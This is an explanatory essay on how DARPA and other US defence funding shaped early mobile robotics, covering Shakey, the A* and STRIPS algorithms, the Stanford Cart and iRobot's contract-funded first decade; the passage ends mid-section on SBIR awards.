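# Military funding and the origins of mobile robotics: DARPA, iRobot and the difficulty of separating robotics from defence

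## Mobile robots and how the United States military pays for research

A mobile robot is a machine that moves through its surroundings and uses sensors to decide at least part of what it does. Robot vacuum cleaners and driverless cars are mobile robots, but a welding arm bolted to a car assembly line is not. The military funded much of the early American research on mobile robots, chiefly through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the Department of Defense set up in 1958 under the name ARPA. Military money also reaches robotics through awards to small businesses and occasional cash-prize contests. How much the field owes to this funding is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing what the armed forces wanted from robots and on what terms they paid.

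### Why moving is harder than repeating

A factory arm can work while sensing almost nothing around it because each part, such as a car door, always arrives in the same place. To program the arm, a worker moves it by hand through the task, and the controller records the motion and plays it back. Colonel Mark Swinson, who managed DARPA's robot software projects in the late 1990s, described the method in *Development Program Etches Future for Mobile Robots*, an article published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. He said the geometry of the joints is "extremely complex", yet someone with a high-school education and some time on the production line can program the arm.

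Outside the factory, a robot no longer has that guarantee and has to see. A camera provides only brightness values, and software must use them to work out where the ground is, how far away the wall is, and whether a patch of green is grass or a bush with a boulder behind it. For a long time, computers were too slow to do this. According to Swinson, real-time vision had run into a barrier at about 1,000 million instructions per second, and researchers were only then getting faster processors.

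The robot also has to work out where it is. Counting wheel turns gives an estimate, but the error grows with distance. A heading that is off by one degree puts the robot 1.7 metres to the side after 100 metres, even if the wheels don't slip. Landmarks can correct the estimate if the robot has a map of them. In an unknown place it has no map, so it must build one from uncertain positions and then use it to correct those positions.

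The robot then has to plan a route across an incomplete map, and replan when it finds a ditch the map doesn't show. It also has to recover from failures without help. When a factory arm drops a part, the line stops and a technician walks over, but a robot halfway through a minefield has to detect by itself that its tracks are spinning and try something else.

Teleoperation avoids most of these problems because a person controls the robot from a distance, usually through a camera and a radio link or cable, and makes most or all of the decisions. Autonomy is the degree to which a robot chooses its own actions, and most working machines lie somewhere between none and full. Teleoperation is slow, however, and keeps operators occupied. In project summaries from 2008 on the government's award page for *iRobot Corp*, a Massachusetts robot maker, the company's engineers complained that small ground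 robots in the field were slow and gave their operators a poor view of the surroundings, and that each surveillance robot occupied one person. The company wanted money to fix these faults, so it had reason to emphasize them. Still, a robot with a full-time operator moves a soldier out of danger but doesn't free one for other work.

### What the armed forces wanted

For some jobs, moving the soldier out of danger was enough. Bomb disposal suits teleoperation because the work is slow and the technician can stand within radio range. By the late 1990s, Swinson said, virtually every major police department in the country had a bomb disposal robot. He expected to use many small robots at once for mine clearing, which covers a lot of ground. He also wanted reconnaissance on the ground to match what commanders already got from unmanned aircraft.

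One military use of mobile robots is carrying supplies. Trucks on known roads are easy targets, and a truck without a crew puts fewer people at risk. Interest in machines that carry loads over rough ground goes back at least to the Vietnam War, when DARPA funded a "mechanical elephant" for jungle transport. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), the agency's director, Eberhardt Rechtin, called it a "damn fool" project and ended it before Congress could examine it.

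Apart from bomb disposal, these jobs require a good deal of autonomy. In the summer of 1998 DARPA launched the Mobile Autonomous Robot Software (MARS) programme to develop software that would let robots cope with unpredictable surroundings without constant commands or a good data link.

None of this ability is military in itself. The AFCEA article opens with a forecast that autonomous machines would "patrol battlefields and vacuum the floors in homes". Engineers and officials call a technology dual use when it serves both military and civilian purposes. Navigation is a clear example, because a robot has to solve much the same problem to cross an unfamiliar living room as to cross an unfamiliar cellar in a war zone.

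### The DARPA programme

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. In 2021 it had about 100 programme managers, whom it hires for limited terms, generally three to five years, often from universities or industry. Each manager is expected to start a new programme by picking a problem, persuading the head of a technical office and the agency's director to back it, and inviting proposals from companies, universities and non-profit institutes. The manager chooses among the proposals and may ask outside experts to review them, but does not have to. At the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of university science, managers generally inherit their programmes and must use review panels, whose rankings largely determine who gets the money.

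The manager then usually pays several teams at once. In MARS, for example, some researchers wanted to build robots up from simple insect-like reactions, while others wanted to go straight to human-like learning. Swinson planned to fund the rival schools for several years, have them compete and give more money to whatever looked most promising. DARPA normally stops at proof of concept, and someone else, often one of the armed services or a company, has to turn the result into equipment.

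So the manager sets the goal, with the approval of two superiors. The agency bears most of the risk of failure because it pays for the effort, so a team whose robot never works is still paid, though it may not get the next contract. The team normally keeps ownership of what it makes, and the government takes a licence to use it, the breadth of which depends on who paid for the development. Defence procurement rules apply one clause to non-commercial technology that a firm developed in any part at government expense, and another to commercial products that it developed entirely with private money. A company that brings a finished robot to the Pentagon therefore gives up fewer rights than one that builds its robot on a DARPA contract.

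The Congressional Research Service also collected complaints about the model. One is that rapid turnover can leave the agency with so little institutional memory that it funds the same work twice. Another is that the agency may keep drawing on the same circle of researchers, because current and former managers recruit the new ones. If so, the military's goals for robotics may have come partly from the laboratories that later received the money.

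### Basic research, applied research and the size of the budget

The Pentagon sorts its research and development spending into eight categories, numbered 6.1 to 6.8. Basic research (6.1) seeks knowledge without a specific product in mind, and applied research (6.2) works toward a stated military need. The department calls these two and advanced technology development (6.3) science and technology. The remaining categories cover prototypes, finished systems, upgrades and administration. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts the first three categories at $18.9 billion in fiscal year 2025, or 13 per cent of all military research and development. Upgrades to systems already in use or close to production took 37 per cent. In 2021 DARPA spent nearly all its money in the first three categories, with 15 per cent on basic research, 39 on applied research and 44 on advanced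 technology development.

The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) contains official accounts that can be compared over three years. The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. American fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | All military research and development | Basic research (6.1) | Applied research (6.2) |
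| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, actual | $143.3 billion | $2.68 billion | $6.23 billion |
| 2026, annual appropriations | $144.9 billion | $2.35 billion | $7.16 billion |
| 2026, with extra money from a 2025 budget law | $210.4 billion | $2.40 billion | $7.94 billion |
| 2027, request | $343.7 billion | $2.14 billion | $6.09 billion |

Congress can change the amounts the Pentagon requests. The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025) requested $5.77 billion for applied research in the 2026 budget, and Congress provided about $1.4 billion more. The 2027 figures are still a request. A Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) text of the defence spending bill was a draft on 15 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

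DARPA received $4.322 billion for 2026, and the President has requested $5.039 billion for 2027, about 17 per cent more, while the total request for basic and applied research falls. The biggest change is at the prototype stage, where the department has requested $54.6 billion for an item named Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $226 million in 2026. Nearly all of that money would have to come from outside the ordinary annual appropriations. The Army's own line for robotics development, by comparison, is $20 million. If Congress agrees, there will be far more money for building autonomous military systems than for research on them.

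The boundary between basic and applied research is less firm than the budget codes suggest. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, searched 7,187 Pentagon funding calls from 2007 to 2023. One Navy call covered basic and applied research in a single programme, and an Army call for work on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, mentioned artillery targeting as a possible use. Another call offered fellowships for the most open-ended kind of basic research but required the work to relate to "long-term national security needs". According to the study, research goals are set in a two-way process, in which researchers fit their proposals to military priorities and the military takes up ideas that laboratories already offer. The contract, rather than the budget code, determines who bears the risk and who keeps the rights.

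### Awards to small businesses

Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research programme, SBIR, in 1982. Federal agencies that spend $100 million or more a year on outside research must reserve 3.2 per cent of that money for small firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The firms must be American-owned and for-profit, with fewer than 500 employees. A smaller related programme, STTR, funds firms that work with a university or other research institution. *Small Business Research Programs* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports more than 6,400 awards from the two programmes in fiscal 2024.

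The agency first publishes a list of problems it wants solved. A firm that answers well gets a Phase I award, typically $50,000 to $275,000 for six to twelve months, to show that its idea can work. Phase II provides $400,000 to $1.8 million for about two years of further development, and is normally open only to firms that got through Phase I. Phase III comes with no SBIR money, so the firm must find private customers or an agency that will buy from another part of its budget. Under one Pentagon topic, on natural communication between people and robots, iRobot received $99,960 in 2007 and $730,965 in 2009.

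Here too the military sets the goal, at least on paper, since awards must meet what the Department of War calls "stated agency needs or missions". The government carries the technical risk through the first two phases, and the firm carries the commercial risk in the third. The firm does well on data rights. Under the procurement rule *227.7104-2 Rights in SBIR or STTR data*, the government may use most of the resulting data and software but may not freely pass them to outsiders for 20 years from the date of the award. After that it gains a permanent right to use them for government purposes. Until May 2019 firms had only four years of protection plus extensions (Morlock, 2019, *SBA Announces a Major Change to SBIR/STTR Data Rights Protection*), so the robot makers of the 2000s were protected for a much shorter time.

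The programme's legal authority expired on 30 September 2025 while Congress argued over reforms. The Pentagon paused new SBIR activity the next day, though existing awards stayed valid. On 13 April 2026 President Trump signed a law renewing SBIR and STTR until 30 September 2031, the longest extension in their history according to the University of Washington's *Trump signs SBIR/STTR reauthorization bill into law* (2026). *What SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Means for AFRL Contracts* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force's research laboratory was making awards again by June.

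The new law, the *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026), requires agencies to turn down firms with risky links to entities on several government blacklists, including the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. It also creates much larger awards, of up to $30 million, for firms that have already won a Phase II award and can match the money dollar for dollar. At the Pentagon, a senior procurement official must also commit to including the firm's product in the department's spending plans, and at least a fifth of the matching money must come from other defence funds. A robot maker must therefore find a military buyer before it can win the Pentagon's largest SBIR awards.

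### The prize contest

In a prize contest, the agency pays for a result and leaves the effort to the entrants. DARPA announces a task, a date, the rules and a prize, which can now reach $10 million, and anyone who meets the entry conditions may compete. The agency sets the goal even more tightly than in a contract, because the rules must define success in advance.

Prize contests move most of the risk to the teams. If nobody succeeds, the agency keeps the prize money and has paid only to run the event. That happened in 2020 with the DARPA Launch Challenge, a contest to launch rockets at short notice. Three teams qualified for the final event, but only one turned up. It called off its launch because of a guidance system fault, and DARPA closed the contest without a winner. Rights depend on the contest's rules, but an entrant that has paid for its own machine has sold the government only a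 demonstration. The drawback is that only teams with savings, sponsors or a university willing to wait for results can afford to enter. DARPA has sometimes eased this by giving some entrants development money, including in its robot contests.

### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The claim that robotics came out of the defence budget can mean, in its strong form, that there would have been no mobile robotics without defence money. In its weak form, it means that defence money set the field's pace and direction, and that without it the field would have emerged later or worked on other problems.

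A single line of civilian-funded research that produced working mobile robots would disprove the strong form of the claim that mobile robotics came from military funding, unless its defenders extended the claim to components. DARPA counts small GPS receivers among its achievements, so by that standard even a farm robot that steers by satellite depends partly on Pentagon research. A claim that broad would cover most of modern electronics and would not be specific to robots.

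The weak form needs evidence that laboratories changed what they worked on when the military changed what it paid for. Widder and colleagues point to such a case in the neighbouring field of natural language processing, where an earlier study found that the Pentagon's move from patient funding to benchmark tests changed the direction of research. Robotics may be similar. But a programme manager fresh from a university may well write a call for proposals that describes what former colleagues are already building, in which case the money affects how fast the laboratory works but not what it works on.

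## Defence contracts to university and institute laboratories, 1966 to the 1990s

Shakey was a wheeled robot with a television camera. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in Menlo Park, California, built it with DARPA money between 1966 and 1972. Nilsson, who helped build it, calls it the first robot system that could see its surroundings, plan a task and check that the plan was working (*The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, 2010). Many of SRI's proposals and reports survive, and they show how much of the project came from the military and how much from the laboratory.

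### From SRI's idea to an Air Force contract

SRI made the first approach. Its engineers had been interested in "intelligent automata" for several years, and in April 1964 they sent a proposal to the Pentagon's office for research and engineering. *Research in Intelligent Automata (Phase I)* (Nilsson, 1964) listed jobs that seemed difficult but achievable for a machine, such as controlling a city's traffic, playing championship chess and driving vehicles without crews. The vehicles included robots to explore the Moon and the sea floor, submarines to patrol home waters, and "tank-like patrol vehicles" to gather information in hostile surroundings. Only the submarines and the tank-like vehicles were military. SRI wanted three years for basic laboratory work and declined to estimate how long a prototype would take after that.

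The money came through the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory in New York State. The Center requested a proposal on 14 December 1965, and SRI, which had been drafting one since January, replied on 22 December. Cyberneticzoo, a website about old robots, reprints parts of the proposal on a page titled *1967*. The opening sentence is almost the same as in 1964, when SRI had offered machines for "tasks that are presently considered to require human intelligence", but "tasks" has become "reconnaissance missions". The long-range goal was now to develop, between 1970 and 1980, a machine that could gather, process and transmit information in a hostile environment.

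The contract, number AF 30(602)-4147, took its title, "Application of Intelligent Automata to Reconnaissance", from the proposal. A list of SRI's *Publications* gives the title and number and dates the start of the project to March 1966. The military asked for a reconnaissance robot that SRI had been trying to sell for more than a year and a half. This is the two-way process that Widder and colleagues describe, and both halves of it happened within eight days. SRI also had an ally in Ruth Davis, a senior Pentagon research official, whom the team later thanked for getting the project started.

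After the contract was signed, reconnaissance became less prominent in SRI's plans. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, reprints the goals from SRI's first report to the Air Force, in 1966. The team wanted an automaton that could "function independently in realistic environments". A large computer would control a simple vehicle, and nobody would spend time on mechanical arms or on making the computer smaller. The surroundings would be extensive, though the objects in them could be plain. SRI would also do no extensive research on visual pattern recognition, because it thought existing methods were good enough to begin with. This was an odd choice for a reconnaissance robot, which has to recognise what it sees, but it made sense for a team mainly interested in planning.

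DARPA paid throughout, although the contracts passed through the Rome center, then NASA, and then the Army Research Office. One contract, which ended in November 1969, was worth $492,677 (Nilsson, 1970, *Research on Intelligent Automata*). SRI's report titles included the word "reconnaissance" until that month. From April 1970, under the NASA contracts, the reports were called "Research and Applications" in artificial intelligence.

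### The robot and its rooms

Shakey had two driven wheels, a camera, a laser range finder and thin "cat-whisker" sensors that signalled a collision. The camera produced pictures 120 or 240 pixels square, in 32 shades of grey. The computer was far too big for the robot to carry, so it sent commands and received pictures by radio. SRI finished a first version in 1969 and a much better one in 1971. The robot hardly changed, but the team rewrote most of the software and moved it to a larger computer, a PDP-10 with a little under one megabyte of memory.

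The team designed Shakey's surroundings to make vision easier. The robot operated in a set of rooms with low walls, plain floor tiles and even lighting that removed most shadows. A dark baseboard marked the line between floor and wall. The only objects were large boxes and wedges, and the team painted some of them red because red looked dark to the camera but still reflected enough light for the range finder. Shadows and reflections still caused false alarms, and the software often merged two walls that met at a corner. SRI's researchers concluded that their step towards general vision was "very small indeed".

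The software tracked the robot's position by counting wheel turns and kept a running estimate of the possible error. When the estimated error grew too large, it aimed the camera at a known corner or doorpost and corrected the position. The corrected position was accurate to within 5 to 10 per cent of the robot's distance from the landmark, or 10 to 20 centimetres at about two metres.

The 1969 version planned its routes on a map that divided the room into a grid of four by four cells. The software divided any partly full cell into four by four smaller ones, repeating this where necessary down to cells about 30 centimetres across. Cells could also be marked unknown, and the route planner multiplied the length of any stretch through them by a number the team could set. At one, the planner treated unexplored floor as empty. At higher values, it favoured longer routes over floor the robot had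 already seen.

### A* and the shortest route

Once the robot had a map, it needed a way to find a short route between the obstacles. Methods that guaranteed the shortest path already existed, but they wasted effort by searching in every direction. Nilsson knew of a method by Doran and Michie, for solving sliding-tile puzzles, that scored each position by how hard it looked to reach the goal from there. He suggested scoring each point on Shakey's map by its straight-line distance to the goal. Bertram Raphael, who was running the project, proposed adding the distance the robot would already have travelled. Their colleague Peter Hart concluded that the combined score would always lead to the shortest path, as long as the estimate of the remaining distance was never too high.

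They called the method A*. For any point n, the score is

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is the estimate of what remains from n to the goal. The search keeps a list of open points, which at first contains only the start. It then repeats one cycle. It takes the open point with the lowest f, and stops if that point is the goal. Otherwise it closes the point, works out f for each neighbour and adds the neighbours to the list. If the search later finds a shorter way to a point, it lowers that point's g, and reopens the point if necessary.

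A robot on a small grid can move one square at a time up, down, left or right. It starts at C2 and has to reach F2, but a wall fills E1 and E2. The value h is the number of squares across plus the number up or down to the goal, ignoring the wall. Each cell below shows g + h = f, and a dash marks a square that the search never scores.

| Row | A | B | C | D | E | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
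| 1 | – | – | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | wall | – |
| 2 | – | 1 + 4 = 5 | start: 0 + 3 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 | wall | goal: 5 + 0 = 5 |
| 3 | – | – | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |

The search begins at C2 and scores its four neighbours. D2 has the lowest score, 3, so the search goes there next and runs into the wall. Every open square now scores 5. If ties go to the square with the smallest h, the search tries D1, which is a dead end, and then D3, E3 and F3, which lead round the wall to the goal in five moves. It examines six squares on the way. With h set to zero everywhere, the same search would spread out evenly from the start and examine 14 squares, including all of columns A and B, which lie in the wrong direction.

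Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, proved that their search always finds a shortest path. If the search were about to stop with a path that is too long, some point on the true shortest path would still be open, with its correct g already known. Because h is never too high, that point's f would be no greater than the length of the shortest path. It would therefore be lower than the goal's f on the longer path, and the search would have taken that point first. With one further assumption about the estimates, they also showed that no other method with the same information and the same guarantee examines fewer points.

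SRI first described the idea behind A* in a December 1967 report for the Air Force under the reconnaissance contract. The 1968 paper, however, opens with telephone traffic, printed circuit boards and roads between cities. In 2002 the chief technical officer of a vehicle-navigation company told Hart that his firm, like most of its industry, calculated routes with a variant of A*. Computer game developers use A* to move characters around obstacles.

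A* is probably the project's most widely used result, and nothing in it is specifically military. The idea of scoring positions came from a puzzle-solving program, and other researchers had already published methods that guaranteed the shortest path. Someone would very likely have combined the two without defence money. DARPA's contribution was to pay three people who had a reason to do so in the 1960s, because they had a robot to steer.

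### STRIPS and the planning of whole tasks

A* could plan the robot's route across a room, but to fetch a box from another room, the software also had to decide which actions to take and in what order. SRI first tried using a program that proved theorems in formal logic. The program had to prove that some sequence of actions would put the box in the right place. When the robot pushed one box, nothing in the logic implied that the other boxes had stayed where they were, so the program needed a separate statement and a separate piece of reasoning to establish this. Because of this difficulty, which researchers call the frame problem, plans of more than two or three steps used up the computer's memory.

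Richard Fikes and Nilsson got round the problem in a planner called STRIPS, which Fikes finished programming in about 1970. STRIPS treats everything as unchanged unless an action's description lists a change. Each description gives what must be true beforehand, which facts to delete afterwards and which to add. To go through a door, for example, the robot must be next to the door, the door must connect the robot's room to the next one, and nothing may block the door on either side. Afterwards the planner deletes the fact that the robot is in the old room and adds that it is in the new one.

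STRIPS works backwards from the goal. It looks for an action that would add the needed fact, then treats that action's requirements as new goals, and continues until it reaches facts that are already true. This method came from an earlier program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon. STRIPS could produce a plan of about six actions in two minutes on the PDP-10. Faster planners have replaced it, but many still describe actions in the same three parts.

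In SRI's most elaborate experiment, a person typed an English sentence telling Shakey to block a particular door with a particular box. STRIPS produced a five-step plan that took the robot through two doorways. The researchers then put an extra box in front of the second doorway without entering it in the robot's map. The camera picture showed that the path was blocked, so the software measured the box, named it and added it to the map. Because STRIPS had stored its plan with blanks in place of the names of the rooms and doors, the program supervising the robot could fill them in differently, and it sent Shakey through another room to finish the job. SRI also planned a second task, in which the software would reuse four steps of the stored plan to go back and move the extra box out of the way.

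Accounts of Shakey's speed differ widely. Brad Darrach, writing in *Life* magazine in November 1970, called the robot "the first electronic person" and said it rolled down a corridor at about four miles an hour. SRI's own engineers wrote that it moved "very slowly". Hans Moravec, who built a rival robot at Stanford University, wrote in *Shakey the robot* (1998) that on a very good day Shakey could make and carry out a plan over a period of hours. The engineers had no reason to understate the speed, and their account fits Moravec's much better than Darrach's.

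### The Mansfield Amendment and the end of Shakey

While SRI was rebuilding Shakey, Congress tightened the rules on military research. The Vietnam War was at its height, and many members wanted the Pentagon to spend its research money on military needs. On 19 November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment as part of the defence procurement law for 1970. It allowed the Pentagon to pay for basic research only if the work had "a direct and apparent relationship" to a particular military task. In March 1972 ARPA added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA.

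SRI wanted to continue with Shakey, but DARPA refused and the project ended that year. Nilsson writes in his history that basic research on robots was among the work that suffered when DARPA turned towards applications, a change he attributes largely to the amendment. He is not a neutral witness, since he was one of the people who lost funding, but the dates fit his account and other laboratories were also under pressure. In December 1972 someone at Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory drafted notes "aimed at justifying" further DARPA support. The notes survive in SAILDART's *AI.HIS[ESS,JMC]* (1972), part of an archive of the laboratory's computer files.

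There are reasons to doubt that the law alone ended the project. DARPA kept funding Shakey for more than two years after the vote, including for the whole of the second version's final year. According to Nilsson (2013), in *Understanding Queries and Signals*, the agency's managers also softened the amendment's effect until about the mid-1970s by describing computer research in terms of its applications. Shakey should have been easy to defend in this way, since reconnaissance is plainly a military function and the word was in the original contract. Yet SRI dropped the word from its report titles a few months after Congress had made a stated military purpose useful for securing funding.

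Shakey's results gave DARPA a reason of its own to stop funding the project. The agency had paid for a robot that would one day scout in hostile territory, with 1970 to 1980 as the target. By 1972 the robot could push painted boxes around a few specially prepared rooms. SRI's researchers reported that robots like theirs needed a world where nothing changed unless the robot changed it, and could not accept a second problem until they had finished the first. Most could not make plans of the form "if this happens, do that". DARPA was coming to think that a complete thinking machine was too much to attempt at once, and it began to fund vision, speech and planning as separate problems. In Britain, where the main funder was a civilian research council with no such law to obey, a critical report by the physicist James Lighthill led to the end of Edinburgh's robot project at about the same time.

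DARPA still wanted work with obvious military relevance, and for their next contract the researchers at SRI persuaded it to pay for a "computer-based consultant". The project continued their work on planning and vision, but a person carried out the steps instead of the robot. This is some of the best evidence for the weak form of the claim about defence money, because the same people kept most of their ideas and gave up the robot.

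The amendment's share of responsibility is harder to judge. It probably raised the standard for projects to one that a planning program involving a soldier or technician could meet but a robot with no likely use for many years could not. Raphael later wrote, in a passage that *1967* summarises, that specific research on laboratory robot systems fell markedly after about 1971. Shakey gave its last public demonstration in the summer of 1973.

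### The Stanford Cart

The Stanford Cart belonged to the artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford University, not to SRI, and was first used to study remote driving. James Adams, a graduate student in mechanical engineering, built the four-wheeled cart in the early 1960s with a television camera and a radio link. Radio signals take about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back, and Adams found that with such a delay a driver could not control the cart reliably above about 0.3 kilometres an hour. A driver on Earth would be reacting to a picture of where the vehicle had been, and the vehicle would have moved on by the time the correction arrived. Space exploration therefore provided a strong argument for autonomy.

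The cart then passed to the laboratory, where Lester Earnest and Rodney Schmidt got it to follow a white line on the road at about 1.3 kilometres an hour under controlled lighting. Following a line is fairly simple because the software only has to find one bright stripe and steer to keep it in place. Moravec wanted the cart to find its own way among obstacles. Early in this work, in October 1973, the cart fell off a ramp while a person was driving it, and battery acid got into the electronics.

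By 1979 Moravec's rebuilt cart could cross a cluttered room without help, using stereo vision. The software compared pictures taken from different positions and worked out each object's distance from how much it shifted between them, since near objects shift more than distant ones. After each metre the cart stopped, took its pictures and computed for 10 to 15 minutes. It completed several 20-metre courses, each with three or four swerves round obstacles, but failed on other runs. Each completed course took about five hours, almost all of it spent computing. At four metres an hour, the cart was more than 300 times slower than the line-following version of the same vehicle and too slow to be useful outside the laboratory.

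DARPA's part in the Cart is less direct than its part in Shakey. The Cart's early history shows no sign of a request from an armed service, and the Moon delay suggests a link to the space programme. But the laboratory did owe DARPA its equipment. According to the notes of 1972, proper computers for artificial intelligence research did not appear until DARPA's support made them possible, and by 1967 both Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had suitable ones. The notes were written to argue for more money, so they probably play up DARPA's importance, but the dependence was real enough. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that most federal support for the field had come from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department. A graduate student could therefore work for years on a non-military question in a laboratory that the military had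 largely equipped.

### Strategic Computing and the robots of the 1980s

DARPA returned to large robots with its Strategic Computing programme, which Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) dates from 1983 to 1993. The programme had three major military projects: an electronic assistant for pilots, systems to help commanders manage a battle, and autonomous vehicles. DARPA also funded a "technology base" of research on computer vision, speech and other general problems. This design dealt with the problem the Mansfield Amendment had created, because a university group working on computer vision could now point to a vehicle that needed its results.

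The vehicle was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a large test machine meant to follow roads using cameras and lidar, and later to cross open country. Following a road was harder than following a white line, as the Cart had done, because a real road has ragged edges, its surface changes colour in sun and shade, and the software has to keep up with the vehicle. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh worked on the same problem with Navlab, a van that carried its own computers and had room for the researchers. Shakey's designers had left its computer in another room because they expected computers to become smaller. ALVINN, one of the programs that later steered Navlab, was a neural network, a program that learns from examples. Its examples were camera images recorded while a person drove, paired with how the person turned the wheel.

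Other researchers worked on legged robots, a problem that the designers of DARPA's mechanical elephant had failed to solve. Marc Raibert, who worked at Carnegie Mellon and then at MIT, built machines that hopped on a single leg. A one-legged machine falls over if it stands still, so Raibert's had to balance by moving. He found that he could split the control into separate, fairly simple tasks. The thrust of the leg set the height of the hop, and the place where the foot landed set the speed. While the foot was on the ground, the hip kept the body level. The machines used no map or planner. Raibert later founded Boston Dynamics, the company best known for walking robots.

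Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, questioned the approach that Shakey and the Cart shared. Both robots took a picture, updated a map, made a plan and only then moved, so their slowest calculation limited their speed and every stage had to work. In 1986 Brooks proposed behaviour-based control, which replaces this sequence with a set of simple reactions that all run at the same time.

The lowest layer might only turn the robot away from anything its sensors detect close by. A robot with only this layer will sit in the middle of a room and move off when somebody walks towards it. A second layer makes the robot wander by picking a new direction every few seconds, while the first still keeps it from hitting the furniture. A third layer might look for a distant open space and head for it. Higher layers can override signals in the ones below, according to priorities the designer fixed in advance. If a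 higher layer fails or produces no output, the lower ones carry on, so the robot may lose its destination but still won't drive into a wall.

A robot of this kind can respond quickly with a small, cheap onboard processor because each reaction needs only a few sensor readings and very little computing. But it has no map or plan. SRI's researchers could type an instruction for Shakey to block a particular door with a particular box, but this kind of robot could not follow one because its software does not represent doors, boxes or rooms. That may not matter much for a machine that has to cross rough ground or cover a floor without getting stuck. By the late 1990s DARPA was funding this approach in its MARS programme, and Brooks had co-founded iRobot to build and sell such robots.

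## iRobot's first twelve years: from contract research to the PackBot

Rodney Brooks founded the company with Colin Angle and Helen Greiner, who had also worked in MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. They incorporated it in California in August 1990 as IS Robotics and renamed it iRobot in December 2000. For most of its first twelve years it had no product to sell in large numbers and earned most of its money by doing research under contract. In late 2002 it brought out both the PackBot, a small tracked robot for soldiers, and the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

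### Living on contracts

The best record of the company's early finances is iRobot's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2005), the draft prospectus for its initial public offering. The yearly figures start in 2000, but a rough total for the 1990s can be worked out from them. By the end of 2004 the company had accumulated losses of about $26.9 million, of which about $24.1 million came in the five years from 2000. That leaves only about $2.8 million for the period from August 1990 to the end of 1999. With losses that small, IS Robotics probably had little outside investment and got by on what its customers paid.

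| Year | Product sales | Contract revenue | Total revenue | Contract share of total | Profit or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | $1.9 million | $8.8 million | $10.8 million | 82% | –$3.5 million |
| 2001 | $1.4 million | $12.1 million | $13.5 million | 89% | –$2.6 million |
| 2002 | $7.0 million | $7.2 million | $14.8 million | 49% | –$10.8 million |
| 2003 | $45.9 million | $7.7 million | $54.3 million | 14% | –$7.4 million |
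| 2004 | $82.1 million | $12.4 million | $95.0 million | 13% | $0.2 million |

Royalties, which never reached $1 million a year, make up the rest of the total.

iRobot had not yet launched the PackBot or the Roomba in 2000 and 2001, so its product sales in those years came from other robots. It also made robots for other people's research. Pacis, Everett and colleagues mention one of these, the All Terrain Robotic Vehicle, in *Enhancing Functionality and Autonomy in Man-Portable Robots*. Engineers at the University of Michigan fitted their navigation system to it, and a Navy laboratory in San Diego lent one to a government laboratory in Idaho. All three groups were contributing to Pentagon robot projects, so defence money probably paid for some of these sales too.

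Some of the contract work was civilian or foreign. In 1994 the company took part in a micromachine research centre run by Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry. The prospectus also lists other governments and a few industrial firms as contract customers, but does not give the amounts they paid in the early years.

From 2000 the contracts no longer covered the company's costs. They made a gross profit of $2.2 million that year and $3.5 million in 2001, but the company spent over $6 million a year on its own research, sales and administration. Investors made up the difference, and had bought $7.9 million of preferred shares by the end of 2000, $14.6 million by the end of 2001 and $37.5 million by the end of 2004.

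iRobot's research contracts lost money in 2002, when the company spent $11.9 million on contract research and earned $7.2 million from it. Some research contracts are cost-plus, meaning the customer repays the firm's costs and adds a fee, while others have a fixed price and the firm pays for any overrun. A loss this large almost certainly came from fixed-price work, or from projects whose cost iRobot had agreed to share. The government usually bears most of the risk in the military research it funds, but in this case iRobot's investors bore a good part of it.

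### Robots for minefields

The Navy wanted robots that could destroy mines in shallow water and on beaches. Another small firm, RedZone Robotics, was working on the problem in the early 1990s, and its *Phase I Final Report* (1994) lists the requirements it received from staff at the Office of Naval Research. A submersible would release a group of robots near a minefield. The robots would search at least 100 metres of murky water, down to a depth of about 12 metres, with very little communication. A robot that found a mine would stop beside it, and a charge inside the robot would later explode, destroying both.

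IS Robotics built a six-legged robot called Ariel to hunt mines in the surf. It walked sideways like a crab and could keep going if a wave turned it over. Such a robot had to work without remote control, because radio barely penetrates seawater, and it had to be cheap, because it would blow up with its target. Brooks's behaviour-based control met both requirements because it needs only a small processor and no map. The Navy had a job for the kind of robot that Brooks already wanted to build. But Ariel did not lead to a business. In the summary of its 2005 prospectus, iRobot did not list Ariel among its products or the robots it was developing for the Army.

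Other contracts paid for research further from any product. In January 2003 the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command awarded iRobot $479,156 for work on sensor networks for a "self-sustaining robotic swarm", according to SAM Daily's *Distributed Sensor Networks and Data in Support of Self-Sustaining Robotic Swarm* (2003), a reprint of the official notice. The award added tasks to a contract iRobot already held under the command's 1999 call for proposals. It equalled about 6 per cent of the company's contract revenue for 2003, and a small firm needed a dozen or more such instalments a year to pay its engineers.

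### The small-business awards and the figure of $4.4 million

Advocates of the SBIR programme often present iRobot as one of its successes. *Roomba's Military Roots*, an article on an advocacy website, reports that the company received at least six SBIR awards between 1990 and 2002, totalling about $4.4 million.

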